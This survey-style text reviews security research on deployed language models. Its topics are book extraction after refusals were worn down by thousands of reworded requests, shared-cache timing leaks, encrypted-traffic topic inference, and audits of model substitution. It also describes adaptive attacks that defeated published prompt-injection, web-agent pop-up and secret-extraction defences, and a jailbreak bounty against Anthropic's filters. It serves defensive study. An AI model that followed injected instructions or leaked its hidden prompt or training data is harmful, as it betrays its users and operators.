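Chatbots trained to behave as assistants seldom recite their training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) tested whether training ChatGPT as an assistant had removed memorised text or only made it less likely to appear. A kind of repetitive request eventually made the chatbot abandon its conversational style. Most of what it then wrote was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from its training data, which showed that the text was still in the model's weights. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarises the work, reports that ChatGPT produced training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use.

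In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would reproduce whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended, or their budget ran out. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and complied only after the researchers had tried 258 variations of the request on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

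They scored the output with *near-verbatim recall*, or nv-recall, the share of the book that reappears in long, almost unbroken passages. Suppose a model reproduces one 5,000-word chapter of a 100,000-word book almost exactly, then loosely retells the rest, sharing many short phrases with the original. The nv-recall is about 5%, because the short matches don't count. A model can guess a common phrase but not thousands of consecutive words of a novel, so this measure avoids the guessing problem that made some of the embedding results hard to interpret.

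For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the four results were as follows.

| Model | nv-recall | How the attempt went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Initial refusals, then almost the whole book |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No initial refusal |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No initial refusal |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Initial refusals, then a final refusal after the first chapter |

These are the study's most striking figures, and they are far from typical. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments gave an nv-recall of 10% or less. They mainly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, so the rate for an average book is probably lower. They recovered almost the full text of two books in copyright and two in the public domain from Claude.

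Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and another run might extract more or less. The researchers also chose settings such as reply length separately for each model, keeping those that extracted the most, and did not claim to have found the best ones. The table therefore does not rank the models by how much they leak. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is how much of the book this procedure extracted before the model refused. GPT-4.1 may have memorised much more, as ChatGPT had memorised more than appeared in normal use.

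The study establishes that all four services could output long passages of training data despite whatever filters the providers had in place. This refutes the assumption that training data stays inside the model, at least for famous books that probably appear in the data many times. The experiments don't address whether the services would output a private email that appears in the data only once.

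Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, possibly as part of the usual retirement of older models. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Shared caches

Many providers store the intermediate values computed for a prompt, so later prompts that begin the same way need less computation. If all customers share this *prompt cache*, one customer can guess at another's prompt and test the guess by timing the reply.

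Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024, using their own accounts as both victim and attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker then sent one that began with the same 4,750 letters and measured the time to the first token of the reply. For comparison, the attacker also timed prompts that nobody had sent before. The letters were random so that no real customer would have sent the same ones.

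The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and used a standard statistical test of whether the two sets came from the same distribution. They counted caching as detected only at a p-value below $10^{-8}$, so false alarms are very unlikely. They tested a single account first, then two users in the same organisation, and finally two unconnected users.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at 8 of the 17 providers tested. Seven of these shared a cache between unconnected customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation. OpenAI shared the cache of its embedding model text-embedding-3-small among all customers, but shared the cache of its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation.

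The nine negative results are less certain than the eight positive ones. DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts, yet the audit did not detect caching. The test could miss a cache if, for example, the provider sent the two prompts to different servers or network delays hid the difference in speed.

Gu and colleagues tested whether timing could distinguish cached prompts from uncached ones, but their audit did not recover any other user's prompt. Their scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, where random guessing would give about 0.5. To read a prompt, an attacker would have to guess its opening piece by piece and check each guess by timing. Zhou and colleagues describe laboratory work that did this against open-source serving software, recovering other users' prompts token by token.

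The audit's timings also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was probably decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A server can reuse the values for a shared opening only if the model has this design.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

### A gateway that undid the isolation

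A year later, Fahey (2026) repeated the test in *CacheProbe* through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers through one API. By default, OpenRouter forwards their requests under its own account, so a provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

Fahey tested three providers between 12 November and 8 December 2025, using the same statistical threshold and nearly the same design for each. Some providers also report in each response how many tokens came from the cache, and he used this as a second signal. The table shows his results when two different customers sent prompts with the same opening.

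| Provider and model | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing detected | Reported cache use in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | No sharing detected | Faster replies ($p = 4 \times 10^{-15}$) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing detected | Reported cache use in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

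The providers, models and gateway stayed the same in the last two columns and only the account changed, so the account very likely explains the difference. OpenAI's 4.8% would not pass Fahey's rule, which requires more than half of the requests to report cache use. But random letters from a stranger should never be in the cache, so even a few hits mean some sharing took place.

The Groq results also show that timing tests can miss a shared cache. Every request sent through OpenRouter's account used the shared cache, but the timing test gave a p-value of 0.002, far above the significance threshold. The sharing was detectable only from the reported token counts. Providers' reports of cache use therefore leak information, but they are also the best tool for finding such leaks.

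Neither the providers nor OpenRouter did anything obviously wrong, since the providers isolated organisations from each other as promised and OpenRouter passed on requests as gateways do. Fahey recommends that providers let a gateway label each of its customers so that their caches stay separate. He contacted OpenRouter on 14 November and sent it a draft in December. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not respond after he gave it access.

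### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, sees only encrypted data. Encryption hides the content of a message but hardly changes its length:

$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original} + \text{constant}$$

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. If every packet carries one token, the packet sizes reveal how many characters each token has. "The parcel is late" might appear as 3, 7, 3, 5, counting the spaces. Zhou and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences back into text. The model reconstructed 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and identified the topic of 55%.

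Sending several tokens in one packet hides the length of each token. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, examined what an eavesdropper could still learn from services that do this. They asked whether the sizes and timing of the packets reveal that a conversation is about one particular topic, and did not try to recover any text.

Researchers used a language model to help write 100 questions about the legality of money laundering. They sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the traffic and tested them on held-out wordings. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Google's Gemini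 models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%, perhaps because these models send more tokens at a time.

False alarms matter most in real surveillance because almost nobody is discussing the target topic at any moment. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They report that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper who accepted finding only 5% to 20% of the target conversations would have no false alarms.

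The sample is too small to establish this. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could, at 95% confidence, have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per target, and the eavesdropper would miss most of the targets anyway. The Quora questions also cover varied topics, and it would probably be harder to separate money laundering from questions about tax or banking law. The study tested only one topic. It does show that the topic leaks through encryption at many services, but it is uncertain how useful that would be to a censor or a police force.

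McDonald and Bar Or tested whether adding random padding to packets, grouping tokens or inserting extra packets would protect against the attack. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Several providers introduced initial countermeasures after hearing from the researchers. Whisper Leak also tested an earlier fix. Grouping tokens prevents attackers from reconstructing text from token lengths, but it leaves a weaker signal about the topic.

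### Whether the provider serves the advertised model

A company that has tested a model for security usually assumes that its provider runs that same model. A provider could save money by running a compressed version, or could change the model for other reasons without saying so. The company's test results might then no longer apply.

For openly published models, customers can check, because they can run the original themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the API and to a copy with the published weights, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Single answers can't settle this, because the same model gives different answers each time. Their best tests use the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

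$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the API, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference copy, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are. If the API and the reference copy run the same model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is zero.

For half of the kinds of change tried, the test detected the change at least 77.4% of the time, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for four of Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

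A difference does not prove cheating. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the same Llama model on two types of graphics card and finds that the maximum mean discrepancy test detected a difference 14% of the time. If that rate applied to the 31 endpoints, hardware alone would account for four or five of the eleven differences. The same paper traces a difference in a Mistral model served by Hugging Face to an API that dropped the space at the start of each answer. The other 20 endpoints may still have been altered, since the test misses some changes.

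Customers can't run this test on closed models because they have no reference copy. They can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, which shows that something changed but not what. They could have learned more from the output scores, but providers restricted access to them. Finlayson and colleagues argued for keeping the scores available because each model's scores lie in their own low-dimensional space, which works like a fingerprint. If the scores change but the space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or adjusted part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the model. Restricting access protected some details of the models but also removed one of the few ways customers had to check them.

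### How long a result remains true

Researchers rarely run nearly the same test on the same providers a year apart, as they did in the two caching audits. Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in 2024 but no longer did in late 2025 when customers reached it directly, which suggests that it had fixed the problem, though not for those who came through OpenRouter. The first audit found no caching at Groq, which had introduced it by the second. The evidence on OpenAI is incomplete because its embedding model had the shared cache in 2024, and Fahey tested only a chat model that had not shared its cache with strangers even then.

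Each result therefore describes one model at one provider, reached by one route, on one date. Customers who read in 2025 that a provider had fixed its cache could not tell from the announcement whether their gateway had reintroduced the problem. The provider could not easily tell either, because all the gateway's requests came from the same account. Gu and colleagues published their code, as did Fahey, so customers can easily rerun the test on the service they use.

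## Published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Customers can rerun an existing caching test, but properly retesting a defence requires someone to invent an adaptive attack. Researchers have been doing this to published defences for years, first for image classifiers and later for language models. Most of the defences they chose to retest did far worse than their designers had reported.

### Image classifiers and hidden gradients

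The longest record of retesting concerns adversarial examples, here images that fool a classifier through changes too small for people to see. Several groups believed that a detector could recognise such images by some telltale property. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know a detector existed. All ten failed against an attacker who knew about the detector and could look for a change that fooled both it and the classifier.

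*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of these made the gradient useless to an attacker but left in place the images that fool the classifier. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Because the paper covered every defence that met its criteria, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how often such claims failed at that conference. In most later retests, the attackers chose which defences to attack, so those results do not give a failure rate.

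One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how a test run in good faith can mislead. The defence replaces each colour value between 0 and 1 with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s, like mercury in a thermometer. The value 0.69 gets the same row, and a seventh 1 appears only above 0.7. Most small changes to a pixel therefore change nothing inside the model. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows it can't tell which way to change the pixel.

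The designers knew this and built an attack for encoded images, then trained the model on images it had altered. The trained model still correctly labelled 80% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, when the attack could move each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 256.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% result, then tried a different attack. They computed the model's answer with the real encoding, but replaced each sudden step with a gentle slope when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but pointed in a useful direction.

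| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding plus training on altered images | The designers' own attack | 80% |
| Encoding plus training on altered images | Altered images made on another model | 67% |
| Encoding plus training on altered images | Attack with the sloped gradient | 30% |
| Training on altered images only | Standard gradient attack | 47% |

The 67% came from the designers' own evaluation and was a warning sign. An attacker who sees the whole model can also use any attack available to an outsider, so a white-box attack that does worse than an outsider's attack is not working properly. The model with the encoding had learned to resist the weak attack used in training, and was less accurate under a strong attack than a model without the encoding.

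Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all possible random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

### A defence that survived

The method in the last row of the table, *adversarial training*, kept the robustness that its designers had claimed. Madry and colleagues, who developed this version, chose the weights $\theta$ by solving

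$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the attacker's change, which moves no colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The loss $\ell$ is high when the classifier is wrong. For each image, the inner part looks for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Training uses new attacks on the current model at every step instead of a fixed collection.

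Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training below the claimed level. The defence is still modest, because changes too small to see defeat it on more than half of CIFAR-10 images. It also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that were not used in training.

### Replies and a checklist

One group replied to Athalye and colleagues that its defence, which rebuilt each image from patches of clean pictures, might work better against an attacker who did not know exactly how the patching worked. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than the white-box one in the group's paper. Another group said they had never meant their detection measure as a defence, but they had reported trying and failing to evade it, which readers could easily take as evidence that it was secure. Athalye and colleagues found that the measure missed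 some altered images even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some defences hide the gradient without showing these signs, so passing the checklist is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

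By 2020 most researchers accepted that they should test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke 13 defences from leading conferences whose designers had all attempted such attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be carefully tuned to its target defence.

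### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language model defences are worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago. Many researchers run a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections against their defence. Others run a published attack algorithm with little computation and do not adapt it to the defence. Language model defences are also harder to test well. A program can quickly and reliably find the pixel changes that fool an image classifier, but words can't change by tiny amounts, and automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable.

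Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences of four types.

- Prompting defences add text that reminds the model whose instructions count.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate models that screen the input or output and block what looks like an attack.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions again, the content it read must have caused them.

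The adaptive attacks used four families of method, all of which repeat a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. The gradient-based attack uses the model's internal values to choose better words. The reinforcement learning attack trains another language model to write attacks and rewards it when they work. The search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with feedback on how each one did. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks, in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

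| Type | Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
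| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The paper on MetaSecAlign, for example, reported 2% on the benchmark where the search attack reached 96%. The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each original paper's benchmark where they could. Some rows measure harmful answers and others measure hijacked agents.

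The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time once the attacking model had a description of it. MELON compares two runs of the agent, only one of which handles the user's real request, and flags an attack when they behave alike. With the description, the attacking model wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was handling that request. The other run did not follow them, so the two runs differed and MELON did not detect the attack.

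### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

Spotlighting marks which text in the prompt is trustworthy and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which some of the emails, messages or web pages contain an injection. They used a static attack, which is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark, and a search attack that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

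| Underlying model | Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
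| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The most striking result is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign 70B, where the static attack succeeded 1% of the time and the adaptive attack 99%. But the model's developers had already trained it to resist injection templates, and the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent security came from that training. On Gemini, which had no such training, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack.

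The median number of attempts in attacks on Gemini and MetaSecAlign hardly changed with either defence. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a large difference for a test on about 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Spotlighting. They expect that a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

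### What the contest added

Participants in the contest did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, but they could watch the agent's actions after each attempt. Together they defeated every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search. The participants' combined 100% success rate is therefore a reasonable model of the threat to a popular product, which many people may attack, but it exaggerates the threat from any one attacker.

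Success per attempt was often very low. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. On a scenario that tested Spotlighting, the defence seemed to reduce success on Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7% but to raise it on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.8% to 43.7%. These figures are weak evidence about the defences because the contest tested each one on only one scenario and participants varied greatly in skill. Success rates per attempt and per goal can also differ widely. More than 99% of attempts on MELON failed in the first scenario, yet every challenge in the contest was solved by at least one participant.

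### Small agents with no secrets

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had broken eight defences for agents, with attack success rates above 50% in every case. They gave the attacker complete access, including the weights of both the agent and the defence. They used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

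One of the defences, perplexity filtering, blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It is meant to catch the meaningless strings of characters that gradient-based attacks tend to produce, and it caught 65% of them. When the researchers switched to a method that builds strings from plausible words, the filter caught 1%, and the attack's success rate against the agent based on Vicuna-7B rose from 24% to 76%.

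Llama3-8B obeyed only 9% of plain injections without a defence, but more than 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded with defences in place. Much of the increase comes from the stronger attack, because the adaptive attacks add an optimised string that the plain injections lack. The defences did not make the model more vulnerable. To isolate the effect of a defence, a tester has to run an equally strong attack on the undefended model, as Nasr and colleagues did on AgentDojo.

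### The gap in 2026

Two groups measured the gap between static and adaptive attack results in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences against six adaptive attacks, using agents built on two small models. They compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

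Part of the gap between the static and adaptive success rates may come from case selection, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable. The adaptive success rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, perhaps because the attacks had smaller budgets or because small models are less competent at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

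He and colleagues offer a useful explanation for the gap. An agent should take an action only if the user's task calls for it, but the defences they tested check whether the text the agent has read looks like an injection or makes the model behave as if it were one. Because attackers write that text, they can keep the same goal and change the wording until the text no longer has the features the defence looks for. The search attacks automate this process.

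Their own defence trains the model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. They report that each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. Most new defences are tested less thoroughly, but the designers ran these tests themselves, and the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests run by their own designers.

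Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied agents that browse the web for a user by looking at screenshots. The attacker placed a pop-up on a page that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a site the attacker controlled. An adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise the pop-up as many as ten times. The attacks achieved their final goal in about 92% of runs on average, across ten defences for one kind of agent and eleven for another.

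The original pop-ups account for most of the 92% success rate. With no defence, they succeeded in 89% and 92% of runs, and most defences did not recognise them. Averaged over the defences, adapting the pop-ups raised the success rate from about 81% to 92% for agents that also read the page's code, and from about 78% to 92% for agents that see only the screen. Most of that rise came from a few defences.

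| Defence and agent | Unrevised pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, agent that reads the page's code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, agent that sees only the screen | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, agent that sees only the screen | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt, agent that sees only the screen | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard's early success was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the test pages happened to trigger. The adaptive attacker could change the background to try to avoid triggering the check.

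Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the detector now raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups. The success rates before retraining, 87.0% and 91.5%, match those for the unrevised pop-ups, so the 0% also appears to have been measured on those. An attack designed against the retrained detector might raise the success rate again.

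*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) shows the same pattern on a tiny scale. An independent developer attacked his own detector, which caught 19 of 20 attacks from people who did not know its rules and none of the 20 from an attacker who did.

### A filter with no recorded leaks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a defence that withstood an adaptive attacker. They put three secrets, including a database access code, into the hidden instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model played a user trying to extract the secrets. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, basing each round on what had worked before. In total, they tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

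| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's messages as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |

The table leaves out the unprotected chatbot, which leaked everything in the first short test, and a version of the last row without the output filter. The filter is ordinary program code that compares each reply with the hidden instructions and blocks it if it contains any part of them. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The paper describes two configurations, each with three runs of 5,000 attacks, for a total of 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

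The long campaigns give good evidence about how long a test should last. The defence that placed rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of attacks during the first 25 rounds, and revealed only a harmless fragment. A tester who stopped there would have called the defence strong, but its secrets leaked about 2,500 attacks later. Every defence that broke did so suddenly, after a long period of minor or no leaks.

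The result for the output filter is much weaker than it appears. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret verbatim, seven consecutive words of the instructions, or the chatbot's name. The filter looks for the same kind of match, so it blocks almost any reply that would count as a leak. If the chatbot had given away a secret in another language or an encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. The attacking model also built on its highest-scoring attempts, and an encoded secret would have scored zero, so nothing steered it towards the one approach likely to work. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss rewording and encoding. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its tools.

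The result does support the narrower claim that no argument got an exact copy of a secret past the filter's code. Every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually failed when used alone. Combining those defences without the filter still helped, as only 23 of 5,000 attacks produced any leak, and none of the leaks contained a secret.

### How far the retests generalise

A critic can object that the attackers in these studies were unusually well equipped. Zhan and colleagues gave theirs the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues let the search attack see each filter's confidence score. Someone who plants an injection on a real web page usually sees neither, and may never learn whether an agent read it. Four of the retests involved Carlini or Tramèr, who have spent years breaking such defences and are more skilled than most criminals.

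Some of the results answer part of this objection. The contest participants had no scores and no description of the defences. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time with no prior information about the defence. Zhang and colleagues also adapted pop-ups to an agent based on one model and tried them, unchanged, on agents based on two others, where the pop-ups succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own system and use it against one they have never queried.

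The objection about cost is stronger. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, and they reject tests that artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Evtimov and colleagues hold that a defence should make an attack cost more than it brings in, a standard that would give some credit for the extra time. On Gemini, the median number of attempts rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, and it would have risen further had it included scenarios where the search failed. An attacker with a private copy can make 46 attempts with very little time or money, but one who must send each attempt to a monitored service risks being caught every time. None of these studies tested whether a provider's monitoring would have noticed the attack and closed the account.

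The Gemini-based agent completed 74% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a filter, but 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. A company that used either filter would lose almost half of the agent's usefulness and remain open to a moderately patient attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of defence, because they stop careless attackers.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, explaining that their attack would fail by design in most of the scenarios and that such systems suit fewer tasks. The twelve-out-of-twelve result therefore applies to defences that let the model read the attacker's text first and then try to limit the damage.

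### What the survivors have in common

Two kinds of defence withstood these tests. Adversarial training for images did so because its designers had attacked it as hard as they could during training and claimed only the robustness that remained. The output filter relies on a check that the attacker's text cannot override. Designs that fix a plan in advance work on a similar principle, but these studies did not test them.

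A check written as fixed program code can still fail if an attacker can influence its inputs. MELON compares two lists of actions by a rule that no wording can change, but a model that has read the attacker's text produces both lists, so the attacker can make them differ. The output filter has a milder form of the same weakness, because the attacker can influence how the model spells a secret.

A check is more reliable if it examines the harmful act itself. Suppose the company with the support messages lets an assistant issue refunds. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases in customers' emails depends on wording that the attacker chooses. If the payment software blocks any refund above $50, an attacker who gets the assistant to request $5,000 won't receive it. The attacker might still obtain a hundred refunds of $50 unless the software also limits the total. For secrets, Deep and colleagues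 recommend an even simpler measure, which is to keep them out of the prompt and let separate software use them on the model's behalf.

Such limits work only for harms that someone can write down in advance as a rule. A program can check an amount of money or whether a recipient is on a permitted list, but it cannot easily check whether an email summary is faithful or whether an answer about chemistry helps someone build a weapon. For those cases, developers still depend on the kinds of defence that the retests broke.

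## Red-team exercises and incident reports

Large providers use trained filters to stop their models from helping people build weapons, and they pay outsiders to look for ways around the filters. These red-team exercises test the filter together with the model and the software around it. Academic researchers seldom test defences that way. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they evaluate attacks. Much of the other evidence about deployed defences comes from incident reports.

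### A bounty for breaking Anthropic's filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a protection that Anthropic built for its Claude models, using two language models trained to recognise dangerous content. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's reply as it appears and can cut it off at any point. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model turn it into training examples.

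A prototype system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to invite 405 of 800 applicants to attack it, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received a description of the system's architecture and ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets all ten answered. For most of the programme, participants who submitted a method learned which of its answers had counted and could then try once more.

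The researchers collected answers from a version of the model without safety training and listed the key facts in those answers. A language model counted how many of these facts each submitted answer included. A submitted answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safety training.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as unrestricted ones, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports and warn that it may be too high. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the lower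 end of the interval.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so no provider would have deployed it. The scoring also made the attacks look more effective than they were, because very long answers could score points by covering a lot of material. The most successful participants drew out such answers or reworded questions until they sounded innocent.

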